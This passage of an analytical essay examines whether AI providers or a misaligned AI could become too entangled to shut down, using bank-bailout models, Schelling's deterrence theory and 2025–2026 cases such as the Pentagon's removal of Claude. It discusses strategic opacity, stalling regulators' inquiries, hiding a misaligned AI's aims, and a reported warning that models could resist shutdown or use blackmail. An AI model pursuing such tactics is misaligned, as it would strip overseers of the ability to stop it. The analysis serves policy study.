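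Leicht's argument works for Microsoft but less well for companies that borrow heavily to build data centres, such as CoreWeave. Axios (2025) reported that Nvidia chips were collateral for billions of dollars of loans. If OpenAI failed and demand for chips fell, the collateral would lose value just as the borrowers had trouble repaying. Another company could use the chips but would pay less for them. Leicht accepts that much of the boom's paper value would disappear.

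The writer Edward Zitron argues in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail* that AI debt is too small to cause a crisis like that of 2008. He compares the $178.5 billion of American data centre credit deals in 2025 with almost $9 trillion of mortgages in mid-2008, on which financial firms had placed further bets, and concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are "not load-bearing". AI debt has grown since he wrote, but the $650 billion that the International Monetary Fund counted in October 2026 is still only about 7% of those mortgages. The failure of one AI company would probably hurt its investors and some lenders badly without bringing down the banks.

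If a shutdown order stops a hospital's AI model, the hospital needs a replacement immediately. Many large companies already have one available. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 of the world's largest companies, 81% of which were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Customers also change suppliers. Data from the payments company Ramp showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

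Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another substitute that would remain available if one provider were shut down. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that they were about four months behind closed models in the autumn of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform that lets developers send requests to many models, open models processed 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that customers moved their cheap, high-volume work first and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more.

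One customer can switch providers more easily than all of them can at once. Suppose a provider that handles 40% of business AI work has to stop, and its rivals, which handle the other 60%, can increase their output by a tenth. They can absorb only 6 of the missing 40 percentage points, which leaves about a third of all the work without a provider. The stopped provider's data centres could run other models, as Leicht's argument implies, but somebody would first have to transfer the contracts and set up the machines. This might be quick in Anthropic's case, because Google is both its supplier and its competitor.

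### What is harder to replace

A model is only one part of what a customer relies on. In Zapier's survey of 500 American executives, 89% believed they could change AI vendors within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. Two-thirds had already tried, and 58% of those reported that the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected. Zapier sells software for connecting AI to other programs, so it has an interest in making switching look difficult.

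Zapier's survey figures also make the executives' confidence look less foolish than the company suggests. The 58% who had trouble are 38% of the whole sample, and only 11% of the sample did not expect to finish switching within four weeks, so at least 27% had trouble and still thought four weeks would be enough. They may be too optimistic, or their difficult moves may have taken less than a month. A company changing its supplier by choice can tolerate four weeks. If the service stopped without warning, however, that would be too long for companies that relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations, as 27% of executives said theirs did.

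Agents with standing permissions are one reason for the delay. An agent that orders supplies for a hospital needs access to its stock records, email and payment system. A replacement would need the same access, and the hospital would have to decide again what the agent may do unsupervised. The hospital could copy the list of permissions in minutes, but checking that a different model used them safely would take longer, and skipping that check in an emergency would be risky.

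*Tuned workflows* cause similar trouble. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has become part of the systems with which companies test, release and approve software, and that swapping the model would not dislodge it. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to 12 months, whereas switching costs last. Wang and colleagues, who work for an investor in OpenAI and so have an interest in customers staying, also found switching costs rising. However, their survey also found that large companies were doing less fine-tuning (retraining a model on their own data) and were more often writing instructions for ordinary models and sending each task to whichever model suited it. Written instructions are easier to take to a competitor than a retrained model.

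*Lost staff skills* matter most when no other model is available. A bank whose staff no longer check loan applications by hand can switch to a rival's model if one provider stops. If the authority stops every model of that kind, the bank needs people who remember how to do the checks. Contracts and budgets don't record the loss of these skills, so a company may discover it only when it needs them.

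But preparation can make a large difference. When Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone in the summer of 2026, teams that had planned for such an event "barely noticed", according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

### Does indispensability invite control?

Governments rarely leave an essential service entirely to its owners. They set the prices electricity companies charge, inspect water companies and sometimes take them over. A company that made itself impossible to stop might therefore lose the independence it hoped to protect.

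*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls the two companies "too valuable to let die" and proposes nationalizing them if they fail financially. Research would become a public function like that of the national laboratories, and the computing side would be run like a water or power utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and pay would follow civil service rules. Few founders would make their company indispensable to get that outcome. Some banks stay just below a regulatory threshold, which suggests that they dislike even much milder forms of control.

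Customers and governments can also respond to dependence by reducing it, and they have more reason to do so when a company makes its importance more visible. In Zapier's survey, 44% of companies used several AI vendors at once, 42% had contingency plans and 35% included open-source alternatives in their systems. A government could also pay for a second supplier of any service it considered vital.

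A company hoping for a rescue on its own terms would also face political obstacles. Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, regardless of their stock market value. American carmakers got help in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state. Lockheed got help in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs few people, mostly in California, where elections are rarely close. Its strategic value would also be harder to defend after a collapse, since voters would ask why such an important technology had not earned the money its makers predicted. Both AI and bailouts are unpopular, and Leicht thinks a shrewd politician would avoid bailing out an AI company.

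Smith adds that the banks rescued in 2008 were basically profitable and repaid the government, which OpenAI might never do. But Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who called a government backstop "not as insane as it sounds" if politicians really believed the country's survival depended on beating China in AI.

A dangerous model can keep running without a bailout, so the unpopularity of bailouts gives little assurance that it would be shut down. Voters who would resent a bailout might also resent losing a service they use every day.

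Controlling a company also differs from being able to switch off its systems. A government that nationalized an AI provider could replace the board, but the hospitals that used its models would need them as much as before, so the collateral cost C in the rule H > C would not change. Regulating the provider as a utility might make a shutdown harder, because regulators usually require utilities to keep serving their customers. A public owner could, however, order the company to document its systems, make its service portable and practise switching parts of it off. If the government did this before an emergency, it would reduce C over time.

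New owners would also inherit any problem with the AI itself. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models could "resist shutdown", or even use blackmail to keep operating. Replacing the model might not solve the problem either if the old one had helped to build its successor. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models which develop other models could pass on flaws that are difficult to detect or correct.

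### Where each objection applies

The prospect of public control would mainly deter companies from this strategy. Making a company too important to stop may leave the owners and managers who would have to plan it worse off. Smith's argument about creditors and Leicht's about data centres and unpopular bailouts apply only to companies that want a financial rescue. None of these considerations would deter a misaligned AI whose only goal was to keep running.

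The ordinary explanation for dependence most weakens the claim that AI systems create it strategically. Companies are known to want to make leaving difficult, even if their reasons are commercial. But an AI system's usefulness and its developer's wish to sell it already explain the dependence that exists, and no test has yet found an AI system increasing that dependence to protect itself from shutdown.

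A company has little protection from a shutdown order if its customers can move elsewhere, and the same is true of a single model that a competitor's model can replace. This objection is much weaker if copies of the same open-weight model run at many companies, or if the order covers every model of a certain kind. It also assumes that the authority knows who depends on what, and so can tell which customers have a substitute.

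## Whether hidden dependencies make authorities hold back

Authorities often cannot tell who depends on an AI service, or which of its customers have a substitute. Whether this protects the service from a shutdown order depends largely on how they deal with that uncertainty.

### Average damage and worst-case damage

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to stop one AI service. Letting it run will do 10 units of harm. Stopping it will probably do only 2 units of damage, but there is a 10% chance that hospitals and banks rely on it in ways nobody has traced, in which case the damage will be 50. The average collateral cost is

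0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8.

A regulator that wants the lowest expected loss stops the service, because the expected loss is 6.8 if it stops the service and 10 if it leaves it on. If the regulator instead guards against the worst case, it leaves the service on, because stopping it could lead to a loss of 50.

Both would do better to find out first how large the loss from stopping the service would be. They could then stop it if the loss would be 2 and leave it on if the loss would be 50, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8.

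If the service becomes more entangled and the chance of the high cost rises to 20%, both regulators hold back.

| Chance that stopping costs 50 | Average cost of stopping | Regulator minimizing expected loss | Regulator guarding against the worst case | Expected loss if the regulator learns the cost first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | Stops the service | Leaves it on | 2.8 |
| 20% | 11.6 | Leaves it on | Leaves it on | 3.6 |

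Entanglement deters both regulators because it raises the average cost of stopping the service. Opacity that widens the range of possible costs without raising the average deters only the cautious regulator. Both would stop the service if they knew that doing so would cost exactly 6.8.

However, a regulator needs only a little caution to leave the service on. If it gave the worst case a weight of 8% and the average a weight of 92%, it would put the harm from stopping the service at about 10.3.

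Caution can also favour a shutdown. The example treats the harm from leaving the service on as certain, but it might be a 5% chance of a disaster with a harm of 200, which also averages 10. A regulator that compared worst cases would then weigh 200 for leaving the service on against 50 for stopping it, and would stop it. Opacity therefore protects a dangerous system mainly when officials fear being blamed for the damage a shutdown causes more than they fear the damage from the system.

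### Banks that blur what investors can learn

Economists have studied why a bank might choose to be opaque, but mostly with investors in mind. Babus and Farboodi (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Strategic Opacity*, model two banks that each have one risky project with a return between 0 and 1. Each bank borrows from one investor and can swap part of its project for an equal part of the other's. Before the debt falls due, each investor learns how his own bank's project has turned out, but nothing about the other project. He can then take a fixed sum and leave, which closes the bank, or wait for the full repayment. If he waits and the bank cannot pay in full, he gets nothing.

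Suppose the bank has promised its investor 0.5 and its project returns 0.4. If the bank has kept the whole project, the investor knows it will default, and he leaves. If it has swapped 40% of the project for 40% of the other one, it still has 0.24 from its own share and can pay him as long as the other project returns at least 0.65. The chance of that is 35%, so waiting is worth 0.175 to him on average. If leaving would bring him only 0.15, he will wait, and the swap will have saved the bank from closure.

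The same swap can also close a bank that would have survived. Without the swap, a bank whose own project returns 0.6 is certain to repay the investor his 0.5. The swap lowers the chance of repayment to 65%, so waiting is worth 0.325 on average. An investor who could get 0.35 by leaving would now leave, even though the bank would probably have repaid him.

Opacity therefore makes investors more likely to stay when leaving pays little, but more likely to leave when it pays well. If the banks swap their projects completely, an investor whose bank has promised him D gets it with probability 1 − D. His average repayment is D(1 − D), which is at most 1/4. If he can get at least that much by leaving, he will leave whatever the bank promises.

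Banks in the model usually choose an intermediate level of opacity. They swap more than they would if investors could see both projects, so spreading risk explains only part of the swapping. Under some conditions they accept a higher chance of early closure because they owe their investors less if they survive. Babus, Farboodi and Stockler (2025), in *Bank Opacity and Deposit Rates*, reach a similar result for deposits and cite evidence that more transparent American banks pay depositors higher rates. Banks can therefore profit from opacity even if they aren't trying to frighten regulators.

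Neither model includes an authority deciding whether to close a bank. If the comparison holds, a regulator with a good replacement for an AI service would tolerate hidden dependencies less, as an investor with a good alternative does. But unlike an investor, who risks only his own money, a regulator may have to answer for damage to thousands of strangers.

Some evidence about regulators themselves comes from John Gallemore's study of more than 7,000 American commercial banks during the financial crisis. Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, reports that regulators were 10% less likely to intervene in banks that were slow to recognize expected loan losses. The difference was particularly clear for serious measures such as closure.

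The regulators may have known about the losses. According to *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?*, an earlier working paper on the same question, opacity keeps outsiders from judging a bank's risk, so regulators face less pressure to act and can leave a troubled bank alone. However, these banks were obscuring their own weakness, which belongs to H in the rule H > C, the harm of letting them carry on, rather than how many others depended on them. The finding is also a correlation, and banks that delayed bad news may have differed from the others in ways that made regulators more lenient. The finding suggests that an AI provider could benefit from keeping dangerous incidents out of public view even if it reported them all to its regulator.

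### How hidden links spread panic

Opacity can also increase the damage itself. Caballero and Simsek (2013), in *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity*, describe banks that know their own borrowers but not whom those borrowers have lent to. In normal times, a bank needs to check only its own borrower. After a large enough shock, it also needs to know about its borrower's borrower, and so on.

In a hypothetical circle of 20 banks, each bank has lent to the next. Bank A unexpectedly runs short of money, which hurts its lender, Bank B. If the losses stop there, the other 18 banks know they are safe, because none of them lent to A. But if the losses are slightly larger and also reach B's lender, exactly one of the 18 will be hit. None of them can tell which, so each faces a risk of about 6%. If they all prepare for the worst, all 18 will hoard cash and sell assets, even though only one of them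 will suffer a loss.

Those sales make the losses worse. Troubled banks need to sell assets to raise cash, but the healthy banks that would normally buy them are selling too. Prices fall, the troubled banks raise less, and the failures spread further around the circle, which gives the remaining banks more reason to be afraid.

Kaufman and others have objected that chains of bank failures are rare and usually short. In Caballero and Simsek's model, a short chain is enough, because most of the damage comes from banks that are afraid of being next. They quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who told the Senate in April 2008 that a sudden failure of Bear Stearns could have cast doubt on the finances of some of its thousands of trading partners. The argument applies to shocks that banks did not expect or could not easily insure against.

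In the earlier example, suppose this kind of panic added 4 units of damage in either case. The expected loss from stopping the service would rise from 6.8 to 10.8, and even the regulator that minimized expected loss would leave the service on. Opacity can therefore deter an authority that is not especially cautious, provided that the uncertainty leads other people to do real damage.

An AI shutdown would probably cause less panic of this sort. A bank may wait months to learn whether a distant failure will cost it money, but a hospital whose software relies on a stopped model will often find out within minutes, because the software stops working. Customers who didn't know whether they were affected could still hoard capacity from other providers, and those who needed a replacement might then be unable to get one. Lenders could panic too, but mainly if the shutdown order threatened the whole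 company rather than one model.

### Lehman Brothers and the case for waiting

Uncertainty had a different effect on 14 September 2008, when American officials decided not to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Nosal and Ordoñez attribute the decision partly to uncertainty about the underlying problem. Officials hoped that another company would take Lehman over and the financial system would return to normal without public money. Instead Lehman went bankrupt, with effects around the world.

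In Nosal and Ordoñez's model, it can be sensible for a government to wait before rescuing a bank. One of two banks runs short of money. The government does not know whether the trouble is isolated, in which case the healthy bank can take over the other's project, or general, in which case both will need help. Suppose a private takeover is worth 5 to society and a public rescue only 1, because raising the money is costly. Any help is open to both banks, so a healthy bank will take it too, which wastes the difference of 4.

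| Government's choice | Trouble is isolated | Trouble is general |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue at once | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wait | 5 | 1 |

If the government waits and the trouble is general, it loses the first bank's project but can still rescue the second. With these invented numbers, it should wait unless the chance of general trouble is above 8/9. More generally, it should wait if that chance is below

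1 − x / (y + w),

where x is the value of a public rescue, y the value of a private takeover and w the waste on a healthy bank. Cheaper public money lowers the threshold and makes an immediate rescue more attractive.

Banks that foresee this will try not to be the first to fail, since the government may let the first one go and rescue the next. Each therefore wants to hold slightly more cash than the other, until both hold enough to survive without help. Nosal and Ordoñez call this *strategic restraint*. Threats to withhold a rescue are usually hard to believe because of time inconsistency, but here the government's uncertainty makes it prefer to wait. The effect is weaker if luck also influences which bank runs short first.

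The effect also weakens if the banks insure one another against their separate risks. A bank with isolated trouble can then draw on its claims against the healthy bank and last longer. The government can learn from the timing of the trouble whether it is isolated or general, so it has less reason to wait. The effect can disappear for a very large bank that no competitor could take over, because the government may have to rescue it even if it is the first to fail. Smaller banks can then take almost as much risk as the large one. By the same reasoning, an AI company would have little confidence in a rescue if it thought its rivals could replace it, while a dominant company might be very confident of one.

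Lehman illustrates this model but does not test it. The government may also have cared about its reputation. In *Information Management in Banking Crises*, Shapiro and Skeie (2013) point out that both depositors and other banks watch what a regulator does. Depositors may run if they expect no rescue, and other banks may take more risk if they expect one. A regulator that could afford to help may therefore do nothing about a bad bank to look tough. Shapiro and Skeie consider this important in the Lehman episode, though they admit its effect is hard to isolate.

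The same motive could lead an authority to stop an AI service even when stopping it would cause greater losses than leaving it on. If the authority gave way, other providers would learn that entanglement can prevent a shutdown. In the example with a 20% chance of high damage, losses are 1.6 higher on average if the service is stopped, so an authority that put a value of 2 on discouraging other providers from entanglement would stop it.

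Lehman was allowed to fail despite being large, entangled and hard to understand, but its case does not show that uncertainty generally leads governments to withhold help. The FDIC also knew little about the likely damage when it guaranteed Continental Illinois's creditors in 1984, and the Federal Reserve cited the complexity of the financial system as a reason for supporting Bear Stearns. The damage that followed Lehman's bankruptcy may have helped the insurer AIG get its rescue. A firm that hides its dependencies in the hope of a rescue is therefore gambling, and the benefit may go to the next firm in trouble.

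### What happens while the authority waits

Delay works against a firm that needs a rescue, as Lehman did, but in favour of an AI system that is already running.

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterring and compelling in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats. To *deter* someone is to discourage them from acting, so the deterring side prepares and then waits for the other to make the first move. To *compel* someone is to make them act, which requires a deadline because otherwise they can delay forever. Schelling noted that when both sides want to avoid a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has set up the status quo in its favour and left the other with the last chance to avoid the collision.

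An AI provider with many dependants has an advantage against a shutdown order because the service is already running and the damage begins only if the authority acts. A provider that needs a rescue is in a weaker position because it must get the government to pay before its own bills fall due.

Even a regulator with no special fear of the worst case may have good reason to delay. Return to the service with a 10% chance of high collateral cost, and suppose that its 10 units of harm are spread evenly over ten months. An inquiry that reveals the true cost takes one month, during which the service does 1 unit of harm. The expected loss is then

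1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.7,

which is much better than the 6.8 from stopping the service at once. An inquiry is worth making as long as it takes less than about four and a half months. At a 20% chance of high cost, it is worth making if it takes less than eight.

Opacity can therefore keep the service running longer. If the regulator has no answer after the first month but still expects one a month later, the same reasoning supports waiting another month. An obstructive provider could slow the inquiry, for example by supplying incomplete customer lists, without having to persuade anyone that its service was indispensable. The case for waiting is much weaker if the system could do irreversible harm in the meantime, or if dependence on it grows with each month of operation.

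A bank whose losses have wiped out its capital can stay open as long as it has cash, unless a regulator closes it. A running AI service would likewise continue if the authorities did nothing. Gallemore's finding that opaque banks faced fewer interventions is therefore a better guide to whether authorities would order a shutdown than the Lehman decision, because Lehman needed help to stay open.

The law can determine whether an AI service may keep running when authorities do nothing. If the service needed a permit that lapsed every six months, a provider that slowed down an inquiry would risk losing its permission to operate.

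### Why a secret dependency cannot deter

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The Soviets have not yet told anyone about it, so it fails to deter the attack that sets it off. Schelling was one of the experts who helped Kubrick work out the plot, according to Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005). Lindley (2009) uses the film to argue that a threat can create fear only if the other side knows about it. *Dr Strangelove Discussion*, a set of teaching notes on game theory, adds that the Soviets should have announced the machine as soon as it worked and invited American officials to inspect it.

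A completely hidden dependency has the same flaw. If the regulator in the example doesn't know that stopping the service might cost 50, it expects a cost of 2 and gives the order. The dependency fails to prevent the shutdown, and the hospitals suffer.

To deter a shutdown, the provider has to make the authority aware that serious dependencies may exist, but it need not reveal how extensive they are. Whether it gains by hiding their extent depends on how much harm a shutdown would really do. Suppose the authority minimizes expected loss, and would stop the service if it saw a 10% chance that doing so would cause a loss of 50, but not if it saw a 20% chance. At 10%, a provider that knows the loss would be 50 should prove it, as the teaching notes recommend for the doomsday machine, because the authority will otherwise stop the service. At 20%, a provider whose shutdown would cause a loss of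 only 2 benefits from the uncertainty, and would lose its protection if it opened its records.

Strategic opacity is most useful to providers that are less indispensable than they seem, so an authority could take a refusal to disclose as a sign that little depends on the provider. But a provider may stay silent because it doesn't know who uses its models through resellers, or because disclosure would help competitors or invite regulation. A list of critical dependencies would also show the authority which ones to replace first, so even a provider that many critical services rely on might prefer to give a few alarming examples and withhold the rest. If the authority had a register of dependencies, providers would have much less choice about what to reveal.

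Schelling gives an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives carries some in his pocket, and the London police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. He knows the explosives would not protect him without that belief. An AI provider would not need a reputation for carrying out threats. If hospitals depended on its service, the authority's own shutdown order would do the damage, so the authority would only have to believe that the dependence was real.

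Schelling also explained that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters people only if they think they will be safe when they stop. An authority that expects a misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe whether or not it holds back has no reason to leave the AI running for the sake of the hospitals. This gives a misaligned AI another reason to hide its aims.

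The Cold War strategist Schelling also saw uses for uncertainty. He thought a country might keep its enemy guessing to make it more anxious or less prepared. War Room, a publication of the US Army War College, describes his "threat that leaves something to chance", in which chance makes a threat more credible. The idea suits a threat so destructive that no sane leader would carry it out deliberately, because the other side may still fear that events will get out of control. Uncertainty about an AI service is different because the number of hospitals that rely on it is already a fact, which the authority can investigate.

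Uncertainty can also invite challenges. Schelling compared this to a child who, told not to go in the water, puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single step seems serious enough to punish. An authority that didn't know how far the dependencies reached could likewise start by barring new customers from the service, then withdraw it from uses that are easy to replace, checking what broke before going further. Each step would do limited damage and make the next one less uncertain. But the process might take months, which would be too slow for a system that could do great harm in a day.

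## What happened when important AI and computing services were cut off

Regulators rescued the bank Continental Illinois, so nobody could test how much damage its closure would have done. Between 2024 and 2026, several widely used AI and computing services stopped working, changed hands or lost a major customer by government order. These cases provide some evidence of how bad such damage is and whether fear of it changes decisions. No authority in these cases ordered a dangerous AI model to be shut down for everyone.

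### The order to remove Claude

The closest case to a full shutdown began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order took Claude away from an organization that relied on it heavily, during a war and against the wishes of many of its users. Claude kept running for everyone else, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft, Google and Amazon still offered it to customers other than the Pentagon.

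When the order came, Claude was the only AI model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Military staff used it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. It was also part of Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that organizes intelligence and helps select targets.

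The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, traces the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

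On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dependence on Claude therefore didn't guarantee that the government would defer to Anthropic, because it also gave the government a reason to take control.

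Uncertainty about how much agencies depended on Claude did not stop the government from ordering its removal. Officials expected the process to be unpleasant, and one told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". Not every agency knew how much it relied on Claude when the order came. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" three days after the President had told agencies to stop using it. Two days before the ban, Axios reported that the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude. Lin found nothing in the record to show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

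Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported that agencies were switching to rivals such as OpenAI. In court, the agencies called these changes "internal IT housekeeping". They had a legal motive to make the changes sound minor, but probably few of them depended on Claude for anything urgent.

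### Seven months to replace it

Trump and Hegseth gave the military six months to replace Claude. The day after their announcement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and two sources told CBS News that American forces had used Claude in the strikes. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations that used Claude to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

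Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Others complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel, and developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built.

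Palantir faced a larger job because it had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. It had to rebuild parts of the software as well as replace the model. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's errors while its successor made different ones.

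An internal Pentagon memo allowed units to keep Claude beyond the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no workable alternative, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. Units seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. The memo gave priority to removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence, even though interruptions there might do the most damage.

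Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products in defence work. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said most would find it very hard to be sure, because Anthropic's code could be hidden in software they had bought from others. He expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Trade associations told Lin's court that the ban had thrown their members' workflows "into disarray". But Lockheed Martin expected little trouble because it did not depend on a single AI model supplier for any of its work, according to Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*.

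By 10 September, about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago" and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model.

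Other people gave the BBC a different account, republished in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said the Pentagon was still using Claude in late September, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon announced on 5 October, in reply to the BBC's questions, that it had stopped. That was more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline and a little over seven months after his order. Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have preferred Claude, so it is hard to tell how far Maven had moved away from Claude.

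The removal took much less time than Saunders estimated for a single system. The known effects were lost staff time, software that had to be rebuilt, and worried contractors. None of these accounts describes a failed military operation or gives a total for the losses. The damage may have been modest because the Pentagon had several months to prepare and could buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI. An order that stopped all such models at once would have left the Pentagon without those substitutes.

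Fear of the damage did not prevent the order, but it probably explains the long phase-out. In March Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet the military kept using its model in a war for seven months. Lin concluded that officials had never really feared sabotage. If they had, the delay would be more troubling, because a dangerous model could do great harm in that time.

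The government also kept some ties with Anthropic. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in April. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used Mythos models throughout the dispute. When an authority bans a supplier, its own staff may therefore return to that supplier because its product is better.

### Why the appeals court allowed the removal

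Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans on 26 March, and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means.

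The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as a reason to remove the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. The dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

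The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court decided that training a model to refuse tasks could count as manipulation even if the supplier meant no harm. The government had already dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply changed versions later.

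This reasoning is a problem for a company that hopes to protect itself by becoming indispensable. The Pentagon's statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected to a supplier restricting "a critical capability". The more the military needed Claude, the more it had to fear from a company that could withhold it. However, Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and a supplier that never refused a customer anything would cause less alarm. So would a misaligned AI that hid its aims.

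The ruling was not final as of late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

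### GPT-4o and users who wanted it back

People who depended on OpenAI's GPT-4o had no official power but got their way more quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around the model, and others had come to treat it as a friend or partner. They protested online, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying customers. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some people valued it.

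OpenAI could have predicted some of users' attachment to GPT-4o, but it offered no transition period. GPT-5 was not a full substitute for these users because they missed GPT-4o's personality, even though OpenAI considered the new model better at most tasks. The company reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o because users had protested, not because it had feared beforehand that they would. The episode shows that users' attachment can bring a model back, at least when its owner is free to reverse the decision and keeping the model costs little.

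The protection lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure understates demand, because users without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

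By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged delusions and suicide. If those claims are right, OpenAI prolonged a danger in August when it brought the model back because the people most attached to it wanted it. A regulator that ordered such a model withdrawn might face the same protests, and could not end them by restoring it for paying customers.

### The sale of Character.AI

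Character.AI, which lets people talk to AI characters, also had many emotionally attached users, but its service was threatened by bankruptcy rather than a shutdown. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the service would keep running.

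The service stayed available without a government rescue of the company. Replacing the owner took about two months, and users did not have to move to another product. Forty-two state attorneys general did intervene, but according to TechSpot they opposed the sale of users' chats rather than asking for a bailout. Character.AI then said that adults' data would go to the buyer, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not.

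This supports the sceptics' view that an AI company can fail without much damage to its customers. It gives little evidence about whether an authority would dare to stop the service, because nobody ordered it to close. The company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in late 2025, which shows that a service can cut off its most vulnerable users and continue for everyone else.

### Two accidents that revealed hidden dependence

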